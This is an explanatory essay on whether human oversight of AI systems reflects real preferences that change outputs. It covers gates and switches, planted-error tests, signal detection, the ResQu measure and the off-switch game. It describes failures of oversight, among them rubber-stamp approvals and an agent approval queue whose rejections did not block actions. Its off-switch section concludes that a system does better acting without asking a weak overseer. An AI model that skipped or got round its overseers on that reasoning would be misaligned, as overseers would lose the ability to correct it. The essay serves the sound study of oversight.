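# Whether human oversight of AI systems expresses real preferences that change what the systems do

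## What does it mean for an overseer's preference to shape an AI system's behaviour?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means enabling people to rate, approve, veto or review what an AI system produces. Companies use it when they train chatbots, hospitals when software reads scans, and welfare offices when software proposes who should receive a benefit. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene where necessary to reduce risk, and judges it by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. All of this assumes that the overseer has a view about the output and that this view has some effect, but either assumption can be false.

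Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to propose decisions on claims, and a reviewer has to approve or reject each one. In a week the system proposes 100 decisions and the reviewer approves 98. She may have read every file, agreed with the system 98 times because it is usually right, and caught its two mistakes. Or she may have spent a few seconds on each file and rejected two proposals because a required field was blank. The log is the same in both cases because it records only her verdict on each proposal. It doesn't show what she would have done with a different proposal, or whether her rejections stood. A manager may have reinstated both rejected decisions the same afternoon.

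Interpreting the log requires knowing two more things. The first is whether the reviewer has a real preference, meaning a judgement about the output that she would repeat if given an equivalent choice and that she did not merely copy from the system. Both conditions are needed, because someone who approves everything is consistent without judging anything, and someone who picks at random copies nobody but may well answer differently tomorrow. The second is counterfactual influence, which is how much the output would have changed if she had judged differently. Either can be present without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

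| | The output depends on the overseer's judgement | The output does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseer has a real preference** | Effective oversight | An ignored preference |
| **The overseer has no real preference** | Influence without a preference | Neither |

When people speak of effective oversight, they usually have in mind a careful reviewer whose rejections stand, so that her preferences affect the outcome. If her manager quietly reverses those rejections, she still has preferences but no influence. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" here, and give as examples a stop button that does not work and a workplace that by default takes no account of what the person does. Influence without a preference is also easy to produce. If someone paid to compare chatbot answers chooses arbitrarily,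 and a model is trained on those choices, they affect the model without expressing a preference. A reviewer who signs decisions without reading them, and whose signature changes none of the system's decisions, has neither a preference nor influence.

### Where people act on a system

Arbitrary choices can move a chatbot because of the way developers train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters read a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to a large collection of these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between the scores:

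P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers then train the chatbot towards answers that score highly. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that the formula treats each choice as a noisy reading of a real difference in quality. Nothing in the procedure establishes that the rater perceived such a difference. Annotation platforms collect a binary label, and standard pipelines have no later step that corrects it. When Wu secretly swapped raters' choices and asked them to justify the answer they had rejected, most did not notice. A label can therefore enter training even if the rater would not stand by it, although the original choice was not necessarily arbitrary, since people can forget a judgement they really made. A single label has little effect in a large collection, so raters influence the chatbot mostly through their combined labels.

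People can also write rules before a system acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical head of a research group whose AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) handles her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she checked every message, there would be little point in having the agent. So she specifies in advance what it should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Later she inspects the logs and revises the instructions. Her instructions count as oversight only if the agent's behaviour changes when she changes them. If no mechanism makes the agent respond to them, then however thoughtfully she drafted them, they are an ignored preference in the table's terms.

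Many agents ask the user to approve individual actions before they take them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that this gives the user two jobs, getting her own work done and overseeing the agent that does it, and that repeated requests lead people to stop attending to what they approve. What the user sees also depends on when the agent asks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in a low-level command. She may have a real preference about the plan, but she has none about the command because she never saw it.

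Auditors review outputs that already exist. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist can correct an AI-generated report for her current patient, while a system designer monitors performance over many cases and eventually retrains the model. The designer's judgement comes too late to change the reports she examines, but it may change thousands of later ones. Any claim about an overseer's influence therefore has to specify which outputs it covers.

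### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human roles by what would happen if the person did nothing. A person acts as a gate if the process cannot finish without their contribution. In a process that would finish on its own, a person acts as a switch if they can stop it, change it or override the result. These roles correspond to "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but Baum and Laux prefer to start from the causal structure because different disciplines have used those phrases so loosely.

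It is easy to move between requiring a person's approval and allowing a veto without noticing. An established scale of automation levels, which Baum and Laux discuss, places the two next to each other. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The screens could look almost identical. But if the reviewer goes to lunch without responding to a claim, the approval system leaves it unpaid until she returns, while the veto system pays it when the time runs out.

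A gate makes a human act causally necessary, whatever lies behind the act. Baum and Laux say that a mandatory sign-off remains a gate "however routine", but that a person who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is not for that reason an overseer. The reviewer who would sign any file is in this position. No payment leaves the office without her signature, and she could hold one up by refusing, but she never does, so the decisions that leave the office are exactly the ones the system proposed. Counterfactual influence requires the outcome to depend on her judgement, and she has made none. This is nominal oversight, in which a person is assigned and approvals are recorded, but the outcomes are the same as if the system ran alone.

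*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements of this kind "fictional human oversight". It proposes that organisations stop citing the presence of a reviewer and instead test whether the reviewer has the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently.

Baum and Laux go further and reserve the term "human oversight" for the switch. They argue that a person at a gate is part of the process, whereas an overseer stands outside it, prepared and able to intervene. They conclude that a well-designed switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate, which affects how to interpret European rules on automated decisions. This conclusion is sound, but it doesn't require restricting the term. A person at a gate can read the file and refuse, and Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles. They worry that someone whose daily work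 is to keep the process moving will lose the critical distance needed to stop it.

### What the person needs, and what the system needs

So an overseer's place in the process does not settle whether her preference shapes anything. Sterz and colleagues ask what else has to be true of her. They take the purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and argue that a person serves it if and only if she meets four conditions:

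- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would avert it.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the actions open to her and follow through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do what the role is for.

Sterz and colleagues treat the four conditions as matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. For a factory robot, causal power may require a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking and report the problem. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues adopt the same four conditions in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers.

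Causal power bears on whether an overseer's preference influences the system. Epistemic access bears mainly on whether she has a real preference, since a reviewer who cannot see what is wrong with an output has little to base a judgement on except the system's own proposal. Dependence on the system comes in degrees. Baum and Laux contrast a radiologist who reviews a scan that software has flagged with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay. The surgeon's judgement could not have the same content without the machine, but she has not simply copied it. Self-control bears on both preference and influence. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless vehicles on an uneventful night may find her mind drifting and form no judgement, and if she does form one, she still has to act on it.

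Neither question covers fitting intentions. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a racist who oversees a university admissions system overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. His judgement is stable and his own, and it changes which students are admitted. The answer to both questions is yes, but Sterz and colleagues call his oversight ineffective, rightly, given what they take oversight to be for. So the label on the upper left corner of the table suggests too much. A case belongs there if a human preference affects the output, whether or not anyone should want it to.

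Where Sterz and colleagues list requirements for the person, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set one for the system. They were writing against the background of the debate on autonomous weapons, in which, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* recounts, it had become clear that adding a person to a system too fast for human supervision does not make the person effective. Their central condition is tracking: a system under meaningful human control responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, so that if the reasons were different, its behaviour would be different too. They took the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, for whom a person knows a fact only if she would not have believed it had it been false. One of their illustrations is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without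 error until one asked what it would do with a husky in snow. It would have answered "wolf", because most of the wolf photographs it had learned from had snow in the background. Its past answers were correct and it was tracking the wrong thing. A log of 98 approvals has the same weakness as evidence. (A further condition, tracing, requires that one can trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands the system and can answer for it.)

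Tracking is close to the question of influence, but it concerns reasons instead of verdicts. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that, in this theory, control depends more on whether the system's behaviour varies with somebody's reasons than on a causal link between operator and machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons these are, so they may be a designer's, a programmer's or a legislator's. A benefits system that faithfully followed the statute, and changed when parliament changed it, could satisfy the condition by responding to legislators' reasons, even if the caseworker's reasons had no effect and her signature altered nothing.

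The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, whose argument Baum and colleagues take up, holds that a system should respond to the considerations that really count for or against an action, regardless of what happens to move the person. But some of these considerations may hold for everyone, and a system that responds to them is then not responding to anyone in particular. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons attach to roles. Confidentiality binds the research-group head as a member of her institution, and a duty to mentor binds her as a supervisor. They concede that this limits their account to cases where somebody occupies such a role. The account fits a judge or a doctor well, but it is less clear how it helps with a paid rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question.

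Real preferences about single outputs can add up to a result nobody wanted. Suppose the same group head's agent declines several meetings over a week, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Most of the refusals fall on her students, who tend to ask at short notice. If the agent had asked her each time, she might have approved every refusal and meant it, but the pattern would still conflict with a commitment she cares about more than any one appointment.

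### The overseer who never intervenes

If influence depends on what would have happened had things been different, an overseer can have it without ever using her switch. Baum and Laux grant that when someone watches a process and rightly leaves it alone, her watching makes no causal difference to that particular output. But her presence changes what could have happened, because she would have stopped a defective output. They regard this vigilance as a large part of effective oversight. The same applies to the careful reviewer's 98 approvals. She changed none of those decisions, but each went through only because she found nothing wrong with it.

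All of this depends on whether the overseer really would have intervened, and a record without interventions is equally consistent with someone who has fallen asleep. One way to check is a planted-error test, in which an organisation slips known errors into the overseer's normal work. In some cases, timing alone shows that the overseer could not have intervened. When an autonomous car brakes in an emergency, it acts too fast for the driver to correct it, so on Baum and Laux's analysis even an alert driver does not oversee the braking in real time. If she has any influence over it, she exercised it earlier, when she set how sensitive the brakes should be.

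## How can one measure how much an overseer changes the output?

A benefits office that wants to know whether its reviewer would have intervened usually starts with the figures its software already records: how often she approves, how often she overrides and how long each file stays open on her screen. The office can easily read too much into these figures.

### Override rates and review time

Suppose the system proposes whether to pay or refuse each of 1,000 claims, and 20 of its decisions are wrong. Reviewer A overrides exactly those 20, while Reviewer B overrides 20 at random. Both have an override rate of 2%, but A corrects every error. B catches only 0.4 errors on average (2% of 20), so she leaves 19.6 in place and turns 19.6 correct decisions into wrong ones. Her review therefore results in about 39 errors, compared with 20 if the system had worked alone.

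An override rate shows how often a reviewer changed proposals, provided nobody later reversed her changes, but not whether she changed the right ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate need not mean good oversight, and recommends also recording the reasons for rejections and reviewing individual cases.

An override rate of zero is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software that AI models write and test, compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine that sometimes errs is not reviewing. This is nearly right over a long record, but a short record with no overrides may be luck, because if 2% of proposals are wrong, a run of 100 contains no error about 13% of the time. The operator may also be reading everything but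 missing the errors, which needs a different remedy.

The measurement also depends on what counts as an override. A reviewer who rewrites the explanation in a letter but keeps the decision has changed the output, though hardly in the way a claimant cares about. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording joint work by people and AI agents, has reviewers mark whether an edit preserves the draft's intent, so an office can count refinements and reversals separately. Many refinements around one policy clause suggest that the agent decides correctly but explains the decision badly, while many reversals suggest that it decides wrongly.

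Review time is mainly useful for identifying approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the material. Nobody can read a twenty-page file in four seconds, for example. A long review time proves much less, because the file may have been open while the reviewer did something else. Comparing reviewers can also mislead, because an experienced reviewer may need half as long as a new one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the median review time with the time available for a decision, which at least shows whether a competent person could have done the work.

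### Planting errors

The office in the example cannot tell A from B because it does not know which 20 proposals are wrong. In a planted-error test, the office knows which errors it planted, and it can intercept any that the reviewer approves before they reach a claimant. It then calculates her hit rate, which is the share of planted errors she rejected, and her false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound proposals she rejected. It needs both rates because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate.

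*EduPanel* (2026) used the method on experts checking an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts first rated the videos themselves, then saw the system's scores and said how far they agreed. The researchers had altered some of the scores by at least two points, which gave 26 usable planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught bigger errors more often, with a hit rate of 29% for scores two points off and 55% for scores four points off.

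A hit rate depends on which errors the tester chooses to plant. *EduPanel* left out errors that an expert could not have verified from the video itself. That was sensible for a fair test, but reviewers may be worst at catching those errors. In a video on meiosis, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell's life. The AI system noticed the error, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they rated the video unaided.

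The hit rate also depends on how much effort the test conditions allow. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in short financial briefs and gave an AI reviewer a limited number of lookups in the underlying company statements. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These results don't show how people would behave, but an office that tests its staff when they have more time than usual could likewise overestimate how many errors they normally catch. With one lookup, the reviewer checked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by choosing at random. The planted errors may have looked odd in a way that real ones would not, in which case the test overstates how many real errors a reviewer would catch.

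Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. To see how large this effect could be, one has to separate how well a reviewer can spot errors from how readily she acts on what she sees.

### Signal detection

Signal detection theory makes this separation. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for oversight, with a wrong or unfair output as the signal that the overseer has to detect. The theory assumes that each output gives her some impression of wrongness. Bad outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, so she needs a cut-off above which she objects. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two sets in standard deviations. Her response criterion, c, describes where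 she puts the cut-off. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

An overseer who cannot tell good outputs from bad has a d′ of 0, however often she overrides them. A positive c means an overseer needs strong evidence before she objects, and a negative c means she objects readily. For the experts in *EduPanel*, the overall rates of 44% and 10% give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. They could partly distinguish the altered scores from correct ones, but they were reluctant to object.

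Reviewer B rejects 2% of the wrong proposals and 2% of the right ones, so her d′ is 0. Reviewer A's rates are 100% and 0%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds half a case to each count of hits or false alarms and one to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used it when measuring whether people could recognise AI teammates. The correction gives A a d′ of about 5.3, but applied to B's average counts it gives her a d′ of about 0.3, although she cannot tell wrong proposals from right ones. Twenty wrong proposals are too few to measure a weak reviewer's d′ precisely.

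The theory also predicts that planting errors will raise the hit rate. Suppose that approving a wrong proposal and rejecting a right one are equally bad. The best policy is then to override only when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by more than the ratio of right proposals to wrong ones. With 980 right and 20 wrong, that ratio is 49. If the office plants another 50 errors, there are 70 wrong proposals and the ratio falls to 14. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 would catch about 17% of errors without the planted ones and 37% with them, even though her ability to tell right proposals from wrong ones has not changed. An office that reported the 37% as her everyday hit rate would overstate it by about a factor of two, whereas her d′ would still apply to everyday work if the theory's assumptions hold.

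Langer and colleagues extend the framework to unfairness, where the tester must decide what counts as an error before counting hits. A reviewer might reject a ranking because it favours one group of applicants. Her rejection is a hit under one standard of fairness and a false alarm under another. Her d′ then measures how well her judgements fit the tester's standard. If she holds a different standard, she may score badly and still have a real preference.

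### Whether a rejection takes effect

Even a reviewer who spots every planted error may have no influence if the system goes ahead regardless. To check for this, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends picking one approval step and following a proposed action through it to the point where the action would make a lasting change. The tester rejects the action and observes whether the rejection blocks every path to that change. She also alters an action after approval to see whether the system asks for approval again. The author's own approval queue failed this audit. Because the tester chooses the verdict herself, the audit tests the verdict's counterfactual influence about as directly as possible, but it doesn't show whether the usual reviewer would ever give that verdict.

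Real errors that are discovered later are a useful check on both kinds of test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record defects in AI-generated research work, their severity, and whether people found them during review, after review or only once the work was in use. If reviewers found 12 defects and 8 others were found later, the reviewers caught at most 60%. The true figure could be far lower, because some defects may never be found.

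### The ResQu measure

All these detection rates require someone to know which outputs were wrong. In many cases nobody does, or people disagree. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) offers a measure of human influence that does not require knowing the correct outputs. The measure is how much of the outcome remains unpredictable to someone who knows everything the automation did.

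They measure unpredictability by entropy. For an outcome Z with possible values z,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. Now let Y stand for the automation's variables: the data it acquired, its analysis and the action it selected. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows Y. The model contains no other source of noise, so Douer and Meyer attribute whatever uncertainty remains to the human. Human responsibility, in their causal sense of the word, is the remaining uncertainty as a share of the total:

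Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Resp(Z) can also be written as 1 − I(Z;Y)/H(Z), where the mutual information I(Z;Y) = H(Z) − H(Z|Y) is the part of the uncertainty about the outcome that the automation accounts for. Resp(Z) is therefore the share of this uncertainty that the automation leaves unexplained. It is 0 if the automation's variables determine the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of them.

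Take a system that proposes "pay" for half of all claims and "refuse" for the other half, and a reviewer who overrides 2% of proposals at random. Half of the final decisions are still "pay", so H(Z) is one bit. Given the proposal, the decision matches it with probability 0.98, so

H(Z|Y) = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14

and her responsibility is about 0.14. To calculate this, an office needs a log that pairs each proposal with the final decision, and enough entries to estimate the probabilities.

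The reviewer here is B, who picks files at random. A's score is also 0.14, provided that the system's errors divide evenly between "pay" and "refuse" and that nothing else in the system's data predicts them. A and B each changed 2% of the decisions, and the measure does not distinguish which ones. It therefore counts noise as influence. A reviewer who ignored the files and flipped a coin would score 1, the highest possible value, because the system's proposals would then reveal nothing about the decisions.

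The score can also miss influence altogether. Someone who reversed every proposal would score 0, because one could predict each decision perfectly from the proposal. So would a reviewer who read every file carefully while the system made no mistakes. The score also depends on the mix of cases. If the system proposes "pay" for 90% of claims, the same 2% of random overrides gives a score of about 0.27, nearly double, because the decisions were already more predictable. Comparing the scores of two offices with different mixes of cases would therefore be a mistake.

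Douer and Meyer designed the measure for a different purpose, to predict before a system is built how much a person could contribute to it. They applied it to an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless, with an operator who has some information of her own. They assumed an ideal operator, who knows how accurate the machine is and combines both sources optimally. When the machine's d′ is more than double the operator's, her share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as high, her share is close to zero. This is because an ideal operator does best to accept a much more accurate machine's classification nearly every time. Her share is the same whether the machine waits for her authorisation or proceeds unless she aborts, as long as the information is the same and one ignores timing.

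The exception is when an operator weighs the possible mistakes very differently from the designers, for example because she cares far more about sparing civilians. An ideal operator with such preferences relies on the machine less, even when it is much more sensitive than she is. In one such case, where the machine was three times as sensitive, her share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

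### The laboratory test of ResQu

These are predictions about an ideal operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested them on 60 students in Tel Aviv. Each student played a quality-control worker who saw a rectangle on a screen and had to accept or reject it. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. The overlap was large for half of the students, which gave them a d′ of 1, and smaller for the other half, who had a d′ of 2.3. A red or green square showed how an automatic classifier had judged the item. Every student worked with a poor classifier and a good one, 100 trials with each, and earned or lost points according to the result. Douer and Meyer then calculated each student's actual share from the choices.

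| Student's d′ | Classifier's d′ | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The students' share fell when the classifier was better and rose when they could see better themselves, as the model predicts. Three of the four predictions were within 13 percentage points of the actual share. The fourth was far off. It was for a weak human with a strong machine, the situation that worries people most about oversight. The ideal share there was 12%, but the students' actual share was 46%. A second experiment with 30 other students found 43%.

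Douer and Meyer conclude that when a system is far more capable than its human user, the human's share will be small, even if the human formally has a major role. This follows from their model if the user is ideal. Their measurements partly support it, since the share dropped sharply with the better classifier, but 46% is not small. The students overestimated their own ability and overruled the classifier too often. Students and classifier together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the classifier alone, so the students' influence made the results worse, and they would have done better to copy the classifier every time.

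The second experiment also tested the exception for differing values. The students worked with an equally sensitive classifier that flagged items far too readily for their scheme of points. It caught nearly all the defective items but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. The students' share rose to 85%, against a prediction of 73%, so people contribute more when a machine is set to priorities that differ from theirs. Across both experiments, the students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed the measured shares, although the ratings seemed to reflect how good they thought the classifier was more than what they had actually done.

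The formula needs data from many decisions and assumes that neither person nor machine changes over the period. It cannot be used to determine how much each contributed to a single disputed decision. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two further measures for that case. The first starts with the probabilities that a rational person would have assigned to the possible situations, given everything the overseer knew at the time. It compares these with the probabilities based on the system's information alone and on the overseer's own information alone. The closer they are to those based on the system's information alone, the smaller the overseer's contribution. The second measures how reasonable her action was, given the probabilities and what was at stake. Both require an investigator to reconstruct what she knew and valued,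 and the first uses what she should have believed, which may differ from what she did believe.

### Judgements before and after advice

None of the measures so far shows whether the reviewer had a view of her own before she saw the system's suggestion. One can find out by having her record a judgement before she sees the suggestion and give a final answer afterwards. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats the share of decisions with such a record, and how often the record disagrees with the system, as signs of whether a review adds anything independent.

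When the answer is a number, researchers commonly calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the reviewer would have awarded 400 euros, the system suggests 600 and she settles on 450, the weight is 50/200, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the suggestion, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The weight measures the system's influence on her, while the office wants to know her influence on the output. The two are connected, because if her weight is always 1 and the office pays whatever she finally decides, her initial judgements have no effect on the output. The weight is undefined when she and the system agree from the start, because the denominator is zero. Writing down a first answer may also change her behaviour, since she may think harder than usual or stick to what she wrote.

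When the decision is between two options, she either switches to the system's answer or keeps her own. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection to this choice. Let p_H be the accuracy of the person's first judgement and p_AI that of the system. HR is the probability that she takes advice that would correct her mistake, and FAR the probability that she takes advice that would spoil a right answer. Her final accuracy is

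p_H·p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H)p_AI·HR

Suppose that an overseer is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, and that she accepts 60% of the system's good corrections and 30% of its bad ones. Her final accuracy is 0.72 + 0.056 + 0.108, or about 88%. The three terms cover the cases in which both were right, she was right and rejected bad advice, and she was wrong and accepted good advice. She can tell good advice from bad, and the advice has improved her decisions, but adopting the system's answers unread would have given 90% accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* compares this arrangement with asking a second person to break the tie whenever the first person and the system disagree. If all three judge independently and the second person is also right 80% of the time, accuracy is about 93%. This gain depends on the people making their judgements without the system's influence.

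In *EduPanel*, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the system's scores, and they agreed more with one another. The researchers caution that the system may not have caused these changes. No group rated the videos twice without the system, so some of the gain may come from practice. The scores treated as correct also came from a single researcher who had seen the AI's comments. When error was measured against standards drawn from the human ratings alone, it fell by only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

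A prior record shows that the overseer did not copy her judgement from the system, but it doesn't show that she would reach the same judgement again. To test that, the office would have to give her the same facts some weeks later, perhaps under a different name and in a different order, and compare her two decisions.

### Randomised comparisons

A control group solves the problem in *EduPanel*. For each new claim, a computer randomly decides whether the reviewer sees the system's proposal or works without it. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the two groups' average results beyond chance variation must come from showing the proposal. Researchers have run this comparison in real workplaces, with judges who did or did not see a risk score.

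The experiment measures how seeing the proposal affects reviewers' errors, so it can't show whether reviewers improve the system's output. Suppose that reviewers make errors on 5% of claims when they work alone and on 2.5% when they see the proposal. If the system alone would have been wrong on 2% of the claims, the reviewers are making its output slightly worse, even though seeing the proposal halves their errors. To measure the reviewers' effect on the output, the office has to compare the final decisions with the system's own proposals on the same claims, or send a random share of proposals through without review where that is lawful and safe. Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding way oversight can reduce harm "synergy", meaning that person and system together do better than either alone. Demonstrating synergy takes all three error rates, and this example shows none because the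 system alone makes fewer errors than the reviewers do with its help.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, formalise one of these comparisons. They consider a system that decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Blame for adopting this arrangement is

δ = max{0, P(error | system and person) − P(error | person alone)}

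and they then discount it if the arrangement saves money or time. In the example, δ is 0, because errors fell from 5% to 2.5%. The formula is for assigning blame, so it treats a large improvement and no change at all in the same way. Someone who wants to measure improvement should drop the maximum and keep the sign. And since δ uses the person alone as its baseline, it cannot show whether the person added anything to the system.

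An average can also hide a reviewer's influence. If she corrects ten bad decisions and spoils ten good ones, the error rate stays the same although she has changed the outcome of twenty claims. Randomisation does not show which claims would have been decided differently either, because each claim goes through only one of the two procedures. An office that wants to measure both influence and improvement therefore has to count changed decisions as well as errors.

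| Measure | Does it test for a preference? | Does it test for influence? | Does it test for improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and override rates | No | Yes, if the overrides stand | No |
| Review time | Only by ruling out approvals too fast to involve reading | No | No |
| Planted errors, with d′ and c | Partly: shows whether she can tell bad outputs from good by the tester's standard | Only if someone follows her rejections to the outcome | Partly: shows what she can catch, which may differ from what she does catch |
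| Rejecting an action to see whether it stops | No | Yes | No |
| ResQu | No | Yes, but it counts noise and misses predictable reversals | No |
| Judgement before and after advice | Yes, if she also repeats it in an equivalent case | Shows the system's influence on her | Yes, with known right answers and a control group |
| Showing the advice at random | No | Shows the system's influence on her | Shows whether the advice improves her decisions |
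| Final decisions against the system's own proposals | No | Yes | Yes, with known right answers |

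## What must an approval tell a system for oversight to help align it?

The students in Douer and Meyer's experiment overruled a good classifier so often that the results got worse. A system built only to serve them would have done better to ignore their decisions. AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with what people value, therefore needs an account of when a system should leave a decision to a person. In the best-known formal answer, this depends on how much the system can learn from the person's verdict about what they want.

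### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that aims only to do what is best for a particular person but is unsure what she wants. It can take an action worth U to her, where U may be negative. She knows U, but the robot does not. The robot can act immediately, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her either to allow it, which yields U, or to switch the robot off, which yields 0.

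If her answer has nothing to do with U and she approves any proposal with probability q, asking is worth q·E[U], where E[U] is the value the robot expects the action to have. If E[U] is positive, acting yields all of it and asking yields only a share. If E[U] is negative, switching off avoids the whole loss and asking avoids only part of it. So asking is never worth more than the better of acting and switching off. When she presses the switch at random, she may stop the action, but the robot gets no evidence that the action was a mistake.

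Now suppose that she approves exactly those actions for which U is positive. By asking, the robot gets the benefit of the good actions and avoids the bad ones. Compared with the better of its other two options, it gains

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0) }

The expression on the left is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the one on the right is the harm it would risk by acting. Both are positive as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so it does better to ask even when it is almost sure the action is good. This is an instance of a general result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

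Most overseers fall somewhere between these extremes. Let π(U) be the probability that she approves an action of value U. A common model is π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), the same curve that RLHF uses for comparisons, where a larger β means a more erratic person. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction)

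Here π′ is the slope of π, and a correction is any answer that reverses the robot's best guess. The term |μ|·P(correction) is the expected loss from her corrections if they came at random, and σ²·E[π′(U)] is the opposing gain from her approving better actions more often. This gain is zero if her approvals do not rise with U or if the robot is already certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a car that drives a toddler to preschool alone. The car already has the information it needs to act correctly and the passenger is a poor judge of driving, so offering the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

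### A weak overseer at low and high stakes

To see how much information is enough, suppose that an action is good with probability 0.99, in which case it is worth +1, and otherwise bad, at −1. The overseer approves 97% of good actions and 86% of bad ones. If the system acts without asking, it expects 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If it asks, only the actions that she approves count:

0.99 × 0.97 − 0.01 × 0.86 ≈ 0.95

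So asking her is slightly worse, even though her answers carry information. When she rejects an action, the probability that it is bad rises from 1% to about 4.5%, but more than 95% of the actions she rejects are still good.

If a bad action costs 100, acting yields 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, while asking yields 0.96 − 0.86 ≈ 0.10.

| | A bad action costs 1 | A bad action costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.98 | −0.01 |
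| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask this overseer | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Ask a perfect overseer | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The overseer is equally unreliable in both columns. But at high stakes the system does better by following her rejections, because a 4.5% chance of losing 100 outweighs a 95.5% chance of gaining 1. At low stakes, even a perfect overseer could add only 0.01.

Weak oversight is useful only within a limited range of stakes. With these approval rates, asking is the best option only when the harm from a bad action is between about 21 and 112. Above that, the system should switch itself off, because she approves 86% of bad actions, and stopping the rest doesn't make up for the harm those do. If she approved good and bad actions at the same rate, asking would never be the best option, however harmful a bad action was.

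This overseer could add much more without getting better at telling good actions from bad. In signal detection terms, she has a d′ of about 0.8 and is very reluctant to object. If she kept the same d′ but used the cut-off that is best when a bad action counts as a loss of 100, she would approve about 65% of good actions and 34% of bad ones, and asking her would yield 0.30, three times as much as before. Her approval rate would also fall from 97% to 65%, which an organisation that wanted the work done quickly might not welcome.

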